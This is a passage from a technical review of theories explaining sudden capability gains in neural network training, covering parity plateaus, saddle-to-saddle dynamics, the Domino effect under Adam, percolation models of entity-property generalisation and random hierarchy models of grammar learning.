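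All 15 types of network tested could learn parities of two, three or four bits out of as many as 30. Almost all went through a long plateau followed by a rapid drop in error. Three results suggest that training was not simply a random search for the right bits. A random search would sometimes succeed early, but none of a million runs succeeded near the start. Repeated runs from the same starting weights, with different random examples, also finished at similar times. Finally, widening the network stopped helping beyond a certain point, whereas a random search would keep getting faster with more neurons searching in parallel.

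Barak and colleagues found that the search favors the relevant bits from the first step. If each bit is coded as +1 or −1, the parity of k bits is their product. The adjustment to a weight on a given bit depends on the product of that bit and the correct answer. Multiplying by a relevant bit cancels it out of the answer and leaves a parity of k − 1 bits, while multiplying by an irrelevant bit gives a parity of k + 1 bits. A neuron's on-or-off state can correlate more strongly with the smaller parity than with the larger one, in which case the relevant weights are adjusted slightly more. The team proved that this difference in correlation exists for certain starting weights and measured differences of a useful size in the networks they trained.

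These small pushes take many steps to add up. During the plateau, the largest change in any weight since the start of training grew steadily while loss and accuracy stayed flat. The same measure distinguished a network that was learning a parity from one trained on noise. The team also proved that, in an idealised network that multiplies k sums of input bits, with k at least 3, the error stays at 49% or more for a share of training that approaches 100% as the number of bits grows.

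### Longer products and saddle points

That idealised network extends the two-weight model to a product of k factors, and the extra factors make the plateau much longer. Suppose a skill's strength is the product of r equal weights. Each weight w then changes at the rate

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = p\,w^{r-1}(s-w^r)$$

If every weight starts at 0.032 and s = 1, the halfway point comes at 3.5/p for two weights, 31/p for three and 500/p for four. The rise from 10% to 90% still takes about 2/p for three weights, so it is a much smaller fraction of the training run than it is for two.

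Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, proved that the same distinction holds in networks with smooth nonlinear functions between layers. If two layers start with weights of small size ε, the length of the first plateau grows as log(1/ε). If r ≥ 3 layers start small, it grows as $\varepsilon^{-(r-2)}$. Layers that start at ordinary size change the plateau only by a constant factor, however many there are. But the theorem requires the target to have some correlation with individual inputs. A parity of two or more bits has none, so the theorem does not cover the task that most of these toy models use.

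In all these cases, training starts near a saddle point, a setting of the weights where the slope of the loss is zero in every direction but the loss is not at a minimum. In the two-weight model, the saddle point is a = b = 0. A network may pass near several saddle points during training, with the loss plateauing near each one and dropping rapidly between them. Researchers call this saddle-to-saddle dynamics.

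*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) explains where the later saddle points come from. In many architectures, a wider network can reproduce the best solution of a network with one hidden neuron by setting all the weights of its other neurons to zero. The slope of the loss there is also zero, so the wider network can stall at that solution before it starts using a second neuron, and then stall again at the best solution with two. The same argument applies to convolutional kernels, the small filters in image networks, and to attention heads. On this theory, the network adds one or more effective units at each drop in the loss.

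Zhang and colleagues trace the separation between stages to two causes. In linear networks, the cause is the data, because weights grow faster along directions in which inputs and outputs are more strongly correlated. In networks whose units are quadratic in their weights, including a simplified form of attention, the cause is the random starting values, which give some units a head start. Their stages can therefore be well separated even if all skills appear equally often in the data.

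The first drop need not correspond to a single skill either. Rawal and DeWeese found that when a network with one output learns a target made of several features, all of them begin to grow together in fixed proportions. Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2026), in *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, proved that the fastest way out of the first saddle point favours weights that act mainly along one direction, more so in deeper layers. Their proof guarantees only a modest preference, with the main direction at least twice as strong as any other at the sixteenth layer. Both papers cover only the first escape. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) described whether deep networks move from saddle to saddle throughout training as still an open problem.

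### When common skills hold back rare ones

Progress on a rare skill can also plateau because the network is still learning a common one. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Physics of Skill Learning*, trained a network on two parity tasks, one ten times as common as the other. Rapid progress on the rarer task began only after the network had learned the common one, but the rarer task took only about twice as long to learn, not ten times as long. They call this the Domino effect and explain it with three models, each simpler than the one before.

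In the Geometry model, each skill is a direction in the space of all parameters, and its level is how far the network has moved in that direction. With enough parameters, these directions are at right angles, so under plain gradient descent the skills don't affect each other, and learning time is roughly proportional to 1/p, where p is the skill's frequency. But transformers usually train with Adam, an optimizer that rescales each parameter's step according to the recent size of its gradient, the slope of the loss for that parameter. In an extreme version called SignGD, every parameter moves by the same amount at each step, and the gradient determines only whether it increases or decreases. When one skill is common and another is rare, the common skill's gradient determines this for nearly all parameters until the network has almost learned that skill, and only then does the rare skill have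 much influence. With SignGD, the rare skill takes about twice as long to learn as the common one, however rare it is. With Adam, the delay is between those of SignGD and plain gradient descent.

The Resource model leaves out the individual parameters and treats the optimizer's capacity for change as a fixed supply that the skills share. With u again standing for the strength of a skill, and a target of 1,

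$$\frac{du_i}{dt} = \eta\,\frac{p_i(1-u_i)}{N_0+\sum_j p_j(1-u_j)}$$

where η sets the overall speed and $N_0$ represents waste, for instance from noisy gradients. Consider two skills with frequencies of 0.9 and 0.1 and no waste. The common skill reaches 90% at time 1.13/η, when the rare one is at 23%. The rare one reaches 90% at 1.9/η, which is 1.7 times as long, although it is only a ninth as common. If $N_0$ is very large, the sum in the denominator hardly matters, and each skill again takes a time proportional to 1/p.

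The Domino model is the limiting case in which nothing is wasted and each skill is far more common than the next. The network then learns the skills strictly one after another, taking the same time for each. This changes the exponent for training steps. The comparison below uses the quanta model's notation, in which the frequency of the nth skill is proportional to $n^{-(\alpha+1)}$. Liu and colleagues write α for the whole exponent, so their α is larger by one.

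| | Quanta model | Domino model |
|---|---|---|
| Time to learn the nth skill | proportional to $n^{\alpha+1}$ | proportional to n |
| Exponent of the loss for parameters | α | α |
| Exponent of the loss for training steps | α/(α+1) | α |
| Exponent for steps if α = 0.4 | 0.29 | 0.40 |

Published scaling laws don't settle whether the quanta model or the Domino model is closer to the truth. Liu and colleagues cite two fits to the same Chinchilla data. The original fit has exponents of 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for data, nearer to the quanta model's prediction of 0.25 for data. A later replication found 0.34 and 0.37, nearer to the Domino model's equal exponents.

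Liu and colleagues trained networks on multitask sparse parity with 500 subtasks and several settings of Adam. With the best settings, the exponents tended to lie between the two predictions. Michaud and colleagues also used Adam, and the Domino effect may also explain why learning time in their experiment depended less on frequency than the quanta model predicts. They measured $p^{-0.81}$, which lies between the quanta model's $p^{-1}$ and the $p^{-0.71}$ that the Domino model implies at the same α of 0.4.

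The choice of optimizer affects when a rare skill appears, so the skill's frequency alone doesn't determine the timing. With α = 0.4, the hundredth skill takes 630 times as long to learn as the first in the quanta model, but only 100 times as long in the Domino model.

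## Percolation on a graph of entities and properties

In the models described so far, a network learns each skill from that skill's own examples, but in ordinary text, examples of one fact often help with another. Someone who reads that students and lawyers both argue, and that students sleep, can guess that lawyers sleep too. Lubana and colleagues built an artificial language in which a network can make such guesses. They proposed that the ability appears when the facts in the data link up into one large cluster, and derived a formula for when that should happen.

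### What counts as emergence

Lubana and colleagues call a capability emergent if performance on a task that requires it improves discontinuously, several tasks improve in this way at once, and the improvement coincides with the network learning some regularity of the process that generates the data. An earlier version of their paper required only a nonlinear improvement.

The idea comes from physics, where many properties of a liquid change together when it freezes because its particles have formed a crystal. Physicists track the change with an order parameter, a quantity that measures how far the crystal pattern has formed. The equivalent for a network would be a test of whether it has learned a particular regularity, such as grammar. Anyone who knew which regularity a group of tasks shared could test for it directly and anticipate the gains on those tasks.

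The jumps in multitask sparse parity do not meet the second condition, because the subtasks improve at different times. Lubana and colleagues deliberately leave the term "regularity" informal in their definition.

### The language and the tasks

A grammar first produces the outline of a sentence, such as adjective, subject, adverb, verb, preposition, adjective, object. A program then fills in the words and allows only certain words to appear together, as in the earlier example of the man and the telephone. The actual vocabulary consists of labels such as subj5 and descriptor1496, and the English words are only illustrations.

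The standard version of the language has 900 entities, which serve as subjects and objects, and 18,000 properties. Both are divided equally among 10 classes with no overlap, so each class has 90 entities and 1,800 properties. Every property is valid for every entity in its class, but the training data pair each entity with only 270 of them, a random 15%. The other 85% of valid pairs never appear, so Lubana and colleagues could test whether the network accepts them anyway.

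Descriptive constraints determine which properties a sentence can attribute to an entity, as in "the man is tall". Relative constraints determine which subjects and objects can go with a verb. In 80% of the training examples, the network writes a valid sentence from scratch (free generation). In another 10%, it puts shuffled words back in order (unscrambling), and in the last 10%, it writes a sentence that contains given words (conditional generation). The network is a two-layer transformer trained for up to 100,000 steps, with 128 new sentences at each step.

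### Three phases

The network begins to write grammatical sentences after about 100 steps. In the unscrambling task, the share of words it puts in the right place starts to rise at the same point.

At around 1,000 steps, grammaticality reaches its maximum, and accuracy on relative constraints jumps from almost zero to almost perfect. The loss drops on all three tasks. Unscrambling and conditional generation improve suddenly a little later, mainly on sentences that contain a verb and an object. Accuracy on descriptive constraints stays just above 10%, the accuracy expected from choosing properties at random from 10 equal classes.

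Descriptive accuracy starts to improve only at around 10,000 steps, then rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps and reaches 30 to 35%. The other two tasks improve after a short delay.

By then, the network may have generalised, or it may only have memorised more pairs. Lubana and colleagues estimate that pure memorisation would give an accuracy of about 15% after 10,000 steps. That estimate suits a test on randomly chosen pairs better than free generation, where the network generates the property itself and could produce one it had memorised. A comparison of probabilities is more convincing evidence of generalisation. Once the network has learned the constraints, it gives sentences with any valid pair almost the same probability as sentences with pairs from the training data, although most valid pairs never appeared in that data. At the same time, sentences that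 break the constraints become much less probable. However, this comparison doesn't separate descriptive sentences from relative ones.

### From links to clusters

Percolation theory, a branch of statistical physics, studies the clusters formed by random links. Lubana and colleagues apply it by treating the entities and properties of a class as the two sets of points in a bipartite graph, where links only connect points in different sets. The graph has no links when training begins, and each sentence that attributes a property to an entity adds one.

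Suppose the network's training data pairs "woman" with "eat", and "student" with both "eat" and "jump". The data never pairs "woman" with "jump", but the graph has a path from "woman" to "eat" to "student" to "jump". If the network treats entities that share properties as the same kind of thing, it can accept the new pair.

The same reasoning works as a matrix calculation. Let the rows of D stand for man, lawyer and telephone, and the columns for walk, stoic and ring, with a 1 for each pair in the data. Multiplying D by its transpose and then by D again counts the paths of three links:

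$$D=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0\\1&0&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad DD^{T}D=\begin{pmatrix}3&2&0\\2&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The entry for a stoic lawyer has changed from 0 to 1 because one path joins *lawyer* to *stoic*, through *walk* and *man*. Each further multiplication by $DD^T$ counts longer paths. The entry for a ringing lawyer stays at 0 no matter how many times we multiply, because no path connects people to telephones.

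So a network that could follow paths of any length would accept exactly those pairs that lie in the same cluster. The question is then how many links it takes to form a large cluster. Let |E| be the number of entities and |K| the number of properties, and suppose that each possible link is present with probability p. An entity has about p|K| properties, and each of those belongs to about p|E| other entities. Starting from one entity, two links therefore lead to an average of

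$$R = p^2\,|E||K|$$

new entities. If R is below 1, the search soon dies out, after reaching 1/(1 − R) entities on average, including the first. If R is above 1, it can keep growing until it covers a substantial part of the graph. The percolation threshold is where R = 1:

$$p_c = \frac{1}{\sqrt{|E||K|}}$$

A class with 90 entities and 1,800 properties has 162,000 possible pairs. Its threshold is p = 0.25%, or about 400 links. At the threshold, an entity has four or five links on average, and about 80% of the properties have none.

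Above the threshold, an entity is outside the large cluster only if none of its links lead into it, and the same goes for a property. If $s_E$ and $s_K$ are the shares of entities and properties inside the cluster, then

$$s_E = 1-e^{-p|K|s_K},\qquad s_K = 1-e^{-p|E|s_E}$$

These equations are exact only for very large graphs, but they show roughly how the cluster grows in a class of this size:

| Links in the data | Entities in the cluster | Properties in the cluster | Possible pairs inside it |
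|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 440 | 26% | 6% | 2% |
| 600 | 78% | 23% | 18% |
| 800 | 95% | 35% | 33% |
| 2,000 | 100% | 67% | 67% |
| 4,000 | 100% | 89% | 89% |

With 800 links, the data contain 0.5% of the possible pairs, but a network that could follow every path would accept a third of them.

### Does the onset move as predicted?

Each of the ten classes needs about 400 links, so the whole language needs about 4,000, which is the square root of |E||K|. New sentences add links at a steady rate, so Lubana and colleagues predicted that the number of steps before the onset would be proportional to $\sqrt{|E||K|}$. To test this, they held the number of entities at 900 and trained networks on languages with between 14,800 and 38,800 properties.

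They then plotted accuracy against the number of steps divided by a power of |K|, and looked for the power that made the bends in the curves line up. For descriptive constraints, that power was 0.5, as predicted. The timing of grammar and relative constraints did not depend on the number of properties, also as expected.

How strong is this evidence? The largest language has only 2.6 times as many properties as the smallest, and the team judged the alignment by eye. For one measure, the average probability of a valid property, Lubana and colleagues considered any power between 0.5 and 1 plausible before settling on a value near 0.5. They also note that the match with percolation is exact only if the network can follow paths of unlimited length. With shorter paths, more links are necessary and the exponent is higher:

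| What the network can do | Exponent of \|K\| | Delay from the smallest to the largest language |
|---|---|---|
| Memorise a fixed share of pairs | 1 | 2.6 times |
| Follow paths of three links | 0.67 | 1.9 times |
| Follow paths of up to five links | 0.60 | 1.8 times |
| Follow paths of any length | 0.50 | 1.6 times |

The measured scaling is therefore good evidence against pure memorisation. It's much weaker evidence for percolation rather than a simpler process in which the network makes one or two inferences from shared properties.

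Unscrambling is a bigger problem for the theory. Its onset on descriptive sentences scaled as $|K|^{1.5}$. Lubana and colleagues also located the bends by fitting two straight lines to each curve, which gave an exponent of 1.4. When they doubled the number of entities to 1,800, the exponent rose to nearly 2, while the exponent for descriptive constraints stayed at 0.5. They do not explain either result. An exponent of 1.5 means that doubling the number of properties multiplies the necessary data by 2.8. The number of possible pairs only doubles, so even a network that had to see every pair separately would not need that much more data.

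In the same experiments, the rank that the network gives to valid properties during unscrambling bends at a point that scales as $|K|^{0.5}$, even though accuracy on the task does not. The network may learn which properties are valid on the schedule that percolation predicts, and only later learn to use them to order words. Lubana and colleagues similarly suggest that the network needs additional time to learn a mechanism for unscrambling.

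The different exponents are also hard to reconcile with the requirement that several tasks improve at once. In the largest language, the onset for descriptive constraints comes 1.6 times later than in the smallest, and the onset for unscrambling comes 4.2 times later. So the two gains that look nearly simultaneous in a small language would be far apart in a large one.

### The data link up long before the network improves

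If every sentence that pairs an entity with a property adds a link, the formula also implies when the transition should occur. About a quarter of the sentences are descriptive, so each step adds about 32 links, and the required 4,000 links take about 130 steps. Descriptive accuracy begins to rise at around 10,000 steps, roughly 80 times as many. By then the training data has included about 178,000 different pairs, and nearly all the entities and properties in each class belong to a single cluster.

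The delay may arise because the network must see a pair several times before it learns the link. Lubana and colleagues assume at least four repetitions when they estimate what memorisation could achieve. With four, the network would have 4,000 usable links after about 7,300 steps, which is close to the observed onset. But each pair comes up less often in a larger language, so repetitions take longer to accumulate. This raises the predicted scaling exponent from 0.5, which agreed with the observed scaling, to about 0.85.

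Both would fit if each sentence had a constant chance of about 1 in 80 of leaving a lasting link, but the experiment doesn't independently establish that number.

To choose a valid property, the network has to use the identity of the subject. Lubana and colleagues found that in descriptive sentences, attention from later words to the subject stays weak until about 30,000 steps and then increases substantially. The delay may therefore depend more on how long gradient descent takes to build this mechanism, as in the models of the previous section, than on the number of links in the data.

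Percolation by itself includes no weights, learning rate or optimizer. It implies a minimum amount of data, because below the threshold a learner that relies only on these links cannot infer most of the missing pairs. Above the threshold, the information is available, but a particular network may not extract it.

Other experiments confirm that the shape of the graph matters as well as whether its points are connected. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) trained networks on individual pairs of connected points, much as in the artificial language. Larger models improved more on grids than on graphs made of many separate chains. Near the percolation threshold, clusters have few alternative routes and many long chains, so they may be difficult. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) proves that one type of transformer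 with L layers can handle graphs in which no two connected points are more than $3^L$ links apart, or nine links for two layers. When too much of the training data exceeded this limit, the networks learned a shortcut instead of the general method. But these networks receive the whole graph as input, while Lubana and colleagues' network has to store the links in its weights.

A network might group entities by their shared properties instead of following paths. Statisticians call this grouping community detection. Lubana and colleagues point out that the threshold for detecting such groups scales the same way as the percolation threshold. They offer this as support for their account, but it also means that we can't tell from an exponent of 0.5 whether a network is following paths or grouping entities.

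### A transition without a jump

Percolation has a sharp threshold, $p_c$, above which the share of entities in the large cluster grows continuously from zero. Physicists call this a second-order transition. Just above the threshold, this share grows in proportion to $p-p_c$. The share of possible entity-property pairs inside the cluster grows more slowly at first, in proportion to $(p-p_c)^2$, because both the entity and the property have to belong to the cluster.

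The final version of the paper defines emergence as requiring discontinuous improvement, so this transition would not produce emergence by that definition. It does fit the "nonlinear" wording of the earlier version. It also still counts as a sudden gain, since doubling the links from 400 to 800 in the table above raises the share of pairs from nothing to a third.

The network improves even more slowly. Following every path would give access to 89% of the pairs by the time the data contained ten times the threshold number of links. In the experiment, accuracy rose only from about 15% to about 35% over the last tenfold increase in training. The percolation model doesn't cover the most abrupt change, which was the jump in relative constraints at around 1,000 steps.

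### Percolation in the data distribution

In the artificial language, links accumulate during training, so the graph eventually crosses its threshold. Brill (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, applies percolation to a graph that never changes. Each point is a possible input, and neighbouring points are linked if the same function gives the right output for both. A cluster is a context that calls for one kind of behaviour, such as composing a sonnet or writing Python code. Brill places the links at random, on the grounds that the format of an input has an essentially arbitrary relation to its meaning.

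The share of links determines how the loss falls. Well above the threshold, one cluster contains most of the data. The network has a single smooth function to approximate, and the loss falls smoothly as the approximation improves. At or below the threshold, the data consist of many separate clusters of very different sizes, which resemble the quanta of Michaud and colleagues. Brill's theory combines two existing explanations of scaling laws, one based on smooth functions and one on separate skills.

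For data with six or more dimensions, the number of clusters of size s at the percolation threshold is proportional to $s^{-5/2}$. Brill concludes from this that the size of the cluster at rank k is proportional to $k^{-2}$. The quanta model has the same frequency law when α = 1, so the theory would determine α instead of leaving it as a free constant. The loss would then be proportional to the inverse square root of the amount of data.

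Brill's step from cluster sizes to ranks is doubtful, though. Brill takes a cluster's rank to be proportional to the share of inputs in clusters at least as large, which falls with size s as $s^{-1/2}$. But rank is a count of clusters, and the number of clusters of size at least s falls as $s^{-3/2}$. The cluster of rank k therefore has size proportional to $k^{-2/3}$, which declines too slowly for the quanta model's formulas to apply.

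Brill's simulations confirmed the predicted scaling laws over 50 random seeds, using a form of nearest-neighbour prediction, which estimates the value at a new point from the closest known one. But the program grew each cluster outward from a starting point. This favours large clusters, since a randomly chosen point is more likely to lie in a large one, and it produces sizes proportional to $k^{-2}$ by construction. The simulations therefore test how a learner would handle such data but don't show whether percolation would generate it.

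The theory weakens the link between separate skills and sudden gains, whatever the correct value of α. In Brill's model, the network divides its capacity among many clusters and improves on all of them in parallel, whereas in the quanta model it learns each skill completely or not at all. With α = 1 and the usual type of artificial neuron, the best division gives the kth-ranked cluster capacity proportional to 1/k. A network with a million units of capacity would spread them over about 88,000 clusters, with about 88,000 units for the largest and 880 for the hundredth. The loss on each cluster is inversely proportional to its share of capacity. A network therefore starts to improve on a rare cluster only once it reaches a certain size, but its loss there declines steadily as it grows further. Brill expects that even a task that depends on a single cluster may show no noticeable jump.

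### Extensions and the distance to real text

Later work has developed Brill's model mainly as a source of test data for interpretability research, which studies what networks represent internally. Brill (2025), in *Representation Learning on a Random Lattice*, used the model to sort the features that networks learn into context, component and surface features. Brill and Carlson (2026), in *Critical Percolation as a Synthetic Data Model for Interpretability*, added a hierarchy of nested groups to each cluster and trained neural networks on up to two million points. The hidden variables that described the groups were easier to read from the networks' internal activity than from the raw inputs. This is evidence that networks learn cluster structure, but the experiment did not examine when they learn it. The data also contained no text and nothing that corresponded to combining one concept with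 another.

*From Approximation to Emergence* generalises Lubana and colleagues' idea to a graph whose points stand for any regularities or concepts and whose links join any two that can be combined. In this version, a capability appears exactly when the relevant points join into a large component. This generalisation goes well beyond the evidence, which concerns one type of link in one artificial language.

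To move towards real text, Lubana and colleagues suggest searching Pythia's checkpoints for the regularities behind sudden gains. Some indirect support for the clusters comes from a 2016 study, cited by Brill, in which Youn and colleagues compared word meanings across many languages and found almost disconnected clusters of closely related concepts.

The classes in the artificial language share no properties, so no path leads from a person to a telephone. In English, both can be old, expensive or reliable, and this difference may be serious. A few such words would join the classes into one cluster, and a network that followed every path would then accept phrases such as "ringing lawyer". To avoid this, the network would have to give more weight to short paths or to pairs with many paths between them, and the simple threshold would no longer describe its behavior.

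Real words also differ enormously in how many partners they have. For this case, Lubana and colleagues give a more general threshold:

$$p_c=\frac{1}{\sqrt{b_E\,b_K}},\qquad b=\frac{\text{average of }k^2}{\text{average of }k}-1$$

Here k is the number of possible links at a point, and b is the average number of further possible links at a point reached by following a link. The subscripts E and K stand for entities and properties. The probability p is now the share of these possible links that the data contain. A few words that go with almost everything make the average of $k^2$ very large, which brings the threshold close to zero. Growth above the threshold can also become more gradual. For example, if the number of points with k links falls as $k^{-3.5}$, the size of the large cluster grows as $(p-p_c)^2$, whereas in the artificial language it grows as $p-p_c$. In a corpus with word frequencies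 like these, percolation would start early and proceed gradually, so it would poorly explain an ability that appears late and abruptly.

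## Random hierarchy models: learning a grammar level by level

The percolation model covers how a network learns which properties go with which entities, but not how it first learns the grammar. Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023) introduced the random hierarchy model in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* to study how networks learn a grammar. They calculated how many examples a network needs to recover several levels of hidden rules.

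### A small grammar

A program starts with a class label and replaces it with s symbols. It then replaces each of those with s symbols from the level below, and so on for L levels, which produces a string of $d = s^L$ visible symbols. Every symbol has m possible expansions, all equally likely, and no two symbols share an expansion. The program draws these production rules at random before training and then keeps them fixed. The network has to work out the label from the string.

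A grammar with two classes, two levels and two expansions per symbol fits in a small table:

| Symbol | Possible expansions |
|---|---|
| Class A | x y, or y x |
| Class B | z y, or x z |
| x | a b, or c a |
| y | b b, or a c |
| z | c c, or b a |

To write a string of class A, the program might expand A into x y, then x into c a and y into b b, giving c a b b. Each class has eight possible strings. Cagnetta and colleagues call the expansions of one symbol synonyms, because swapping them never changes the label. Replacing c a with a b, for example, gives a b b b, which also belongs to class A.

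A learner can recover these rules by counting. Half of the strings that begin with *a b* belong to class A, and so do half of those that begin with *c a*. All the strings that begin with *b b* or *a c* belong to class A, and none of those that begin with *c c* or *b a* do. Pairs with the same percentage of strings in class A are probably synonyms, so the learner can replace the pairs in each of the three groups with a single new symbol, which shortens every string from four symbols to two. Counting again then shows which class each shorter string belongs to.

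Synonyms have the same correlation with the label because the label influences a pair only through the hidden symbol above it. Two different hidden symbols could have the same correlation by coincidence, but this is rare when the rules are random and there are many classes.

### How many examples does the counting take?

In larger grammars the percentages lie close together, and a learner needs many examples to tell them apart. Suppose there are $n_c$ classes and v symbols at each level. Within one class, L successive choices among m expansions determine which s symbols appear at a given position, so there are $m^L$ routes to that position. They lead to mv possible groups of s symbols, or $m^L/(mv)$ routes per group on average. Because the rules are random, the actual number differs between groups, typically by a relative amount of

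$$\text{signal} \approx \left(\frac{m^L}{mv}\right)^{-1/2}$$

A training set of P examples contains about $P/(n_c m v)$ that have a particular label and a particular group at that position. Chance changes this count by a relative amount of

$$\text{noise} \approx \left(\frac{P}{n_c m v}\right)^{-1/2}$$

The two are equal when

$$P^* \approx n_c\, m^L$$

The vocabulary size v cancels out. With eight classes, eight expansions per symbol and two symbols per expansion, the numbers are:

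| Levels | Length of string | Examples needed | Possible strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 512 | 4,096 |
| 3 | 8 | 4,096 | 17 million |
| 4 | 16 | 32,768 | 281 trillion |

Each additional level doubles the length of the string and multiplies the data needed by eight, so in this example the data needed grow as the cube of the length. In general, $P^* \approx n_c\, d^{\ln m/\ln s}$, which grows polynomially with the length $d$, while the number of possible strings, $n_c\, m^{(d-1)/(s-1)}$, grows exponentially.

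Networks with a single hidden layer don't benefit from the hierarchy. In experiments by Cagnetta and colleagues, these networks needed a number of examples proportional to the number of possible strings. The experiments varied the vocabulary size but used only two-level grammars, so the claim that the number of examples grows exponentially with string length is an extrapolation from short strings.

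### The whole grammar in one jump

The team mainly trained deep convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter at every position of the input. These networks had one more layer than the grammar has levels, and separate ones were trained on training sets of increasing size. The test error stayed close to chance with few examples and fell steeply beyond a certain number. The size of the smallest training set that brought the error below a tenth of the chance level closely matched $n_c m^L$ across grammars with different numbers of levels and expansions. Fully connected networks with more layers than the grammar has levels gave similar results.

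To find out whether these networks had really grouped the synonyms, the team compared a layer's activity f on a string x, on the same string with synonyms swapped (x′), and on an unrelated string y:

$$S = \frac{\langle \lVert f(x)-f(x')\rVert^2\rangle}{\langle \lVert f(x)-f(y)\rVert^2\rangle}$$

A value of 1 means swapping synonyms changes the layer's activity as much as a completely new string would, and 0 means the swap doesn't change the activity at all. This sensitivity fell at the same training-set size as the test error. The curves for different grammars coincided when the team divided the training-set size by $n_c m^L$.

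For the three-level grammar in the table, the networks became insensitive to synonyms at every level at about the same training-set size. The bottom level is the hardest to learn because it is farthest from the label. By the same counting argument, the next level up requires only $n_c m^{L-1}$ examples, or 512, so a training set large enough for the bottom level is more than enough for the higher levels. The model therefore predicts a single sudden gain in classification as the dataset grows.

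A control experiment supports the correlation explanation. The team chose rules that made every group of symbols equally common in all classes, so counting the groups could not help identify the class. Parity is the simplest task of this kind. Deep networks stayed near chance even when trained on more than 90% of all possible strings, except in some of the smallest grammars.

Cagnetta and colleagues also applied the formula to CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. They assumed three levels and between 5 and 15 synonyms, which gives 1,250 to 33,750 examples, comparable to the number modern networks need. But nobody has measured how many levels or synonyms these pictures have, and the predicted range spans a factor of 27, so the agreement is only weak evidence for the formula.

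### A proof for deep networks

The counting argument shows that the training data contain enough information, but not that gradient descent can find it. *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (Ren, Dandi and colleagues, 2026) proves that gradient descent can find it when a deep convolutional network is trained one layer at a time.

Training starts with the layer nearest the input. Each layer learns to predict the label directly from the first group of symbols at its level. One group usually isn't enough to identify the label, so the layer's best prediction is the probability of each class given that group. Synonyms have identical class probabilities, so this output can represent the hidden symbol above them. A fixed random transformation then makes the outputs for different symbols easy for the next layer to distinguish, which keeps errors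 from building up.

At the bottom level, the probabilities for groups that are not synonyms differ by order $m^{-L/2}$. Sampling error shrinks as $P^{-1/2}$, so the first layer needs about $m^L$ examples, and later layers need fewer. This matches the earlier formula apart from factors that grow much more slowly with the length of the string.

The theorem assumes that the network's design matches the value of s, that no group is too rare, and that groups with different meanings in the grammar differ enough in their class probabilities. Ren and colleagues verified the last two conditions for random rules when m, s and the vocabulary grow slowly with the length of the string. The proof does not cover training all layers at once, as is done in practice. It also does not settle the other half of the original conjecture, that shallow networks need exponentially more data.

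### Steps in next-token prediction

Language models don't receive class labels. In *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired*, Cagnetta and Wyart (2024) therefore trained networks to predict the last symbol of a string from the ones before it. The last symbol replaces the label, and a learner can group synonyms by how they correlate with that symbol.

Any two symbols in a string have a lowest common ancestor, which is the lowest hidden symbol that generated both. If that ancestor is at level ℓ, counting upwards from the visible symbols, the typical correlation between them is

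$$C_\ell \approx \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{v^3 m^{2\ell-1}}}, \qquad f = \frac{m}{v^{s-1}}$$

where f is the share of possible groups that the grammar allows. The sampling noise is $1/\sqrt{v^2P}$, so the correlation becomes detectable at

$$P_\ell \approx \frac{v\,m^{2\ell-1}}{1-f}$$

Each additional level multiplies the necessary data by $m^2$, because the path between the two symbols includes one more random choice on each side. With more data, the network can therefore detect correlations over longer distances and use them to reconstruct higher levels of the grammar.

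One of the grammars that Cagnetta and Wyart tested has three levels, two symbols per expansion, 32 symbols per level and eight expansions per symbol. Their formulas give the following values, where the last column is an upper bound on the loss:

| Levels learned | Preceding symbols used | Examples needed | Possible last symbols, on average | Loss at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 32 | 3.47 |
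| 1 | 1 | 340 | 8.7 | 2.17 |
| 2 | 3 | 22,000 | 3.1 | 1.13 |
| 3 | 7 | 1.4 million | 1.7 | 0.54 |

Transformers trained on this grammar improved in steps that qualitatively matched these predictions. When they received only the last one or three symbols before the missing one, the loss followed the first one or two steps, respectively, and then levelled off. In convolutional networks trained on a four-level grammar, the internal activity also changed at the predicted dataset sizes. At each step, the activity became insensitive to which synonym was present but still depended on the hidden symbol above.

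Together, the steps trace out a power law. At higher levels, each one multiplies the reducible loss by about f and takes $m^2$ times as much data as the one before, so the exponent is

$$\alpha = \frac{\ln(1/f)}{2\ln m}$$

In the example, α is 1/3, so 64 times as much data cuts the reducible loss to a quarter. Returns diminish because the remaining rules are deeper in the hierarchy. All the rules are equally common, unlike the skills in the quanta model, where returns diminish because the remaining skills are rare. But this model's average loss falls in visible steps, unlike a language model's, so in its basic form it explains sudden gains but not why they don't show in the average.

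### Same grammar, different onsets

Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues (2025) found in *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages* that convolutional networks can learn the higher levels from much less data than transformers. This is because a convolutional network uses the same filter at every position, so it can learn to group synonyms close to the last symbol, where the correlation is strongest, and immediately apply the result everywhere else. The transformers in these experiments behaved as if they had to detect the weaker correlations at each distance separately.

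According to the theory, step ℓ requires data proportional to $m^{2\ell-1}$ in a transformer and, from the second step on, $m^{\ell+1}$ in a convolutional network. For a grammar with 16 symbols per level and four expansions per symbol, this gives, up to a constant factor:

| Step | Transformer | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,400 | 1,400 |
| 3 | 22,000 | 5,500 |
| 4 | 350,000 | 22,000 |

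The exponent for the average loss is twice as large for convolutional networks as for transformers, and the measured curves agreed with both predictions. To isolate the cause, the team tested networks with local filters that could differ between positions. These matched the convolutional networks for the first two steps and then fell behind, and the rest of their loss curve had the same shape as the transformers'.

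These networks saw new examples at every training step, so the results also describe gains over training time. At first, a transformer's final layer depended almost entirely on the symbol just before the missing one. It then became sensitive to hidden symbols at successively higher levels, while largely ignoring which synonyms expressed them.

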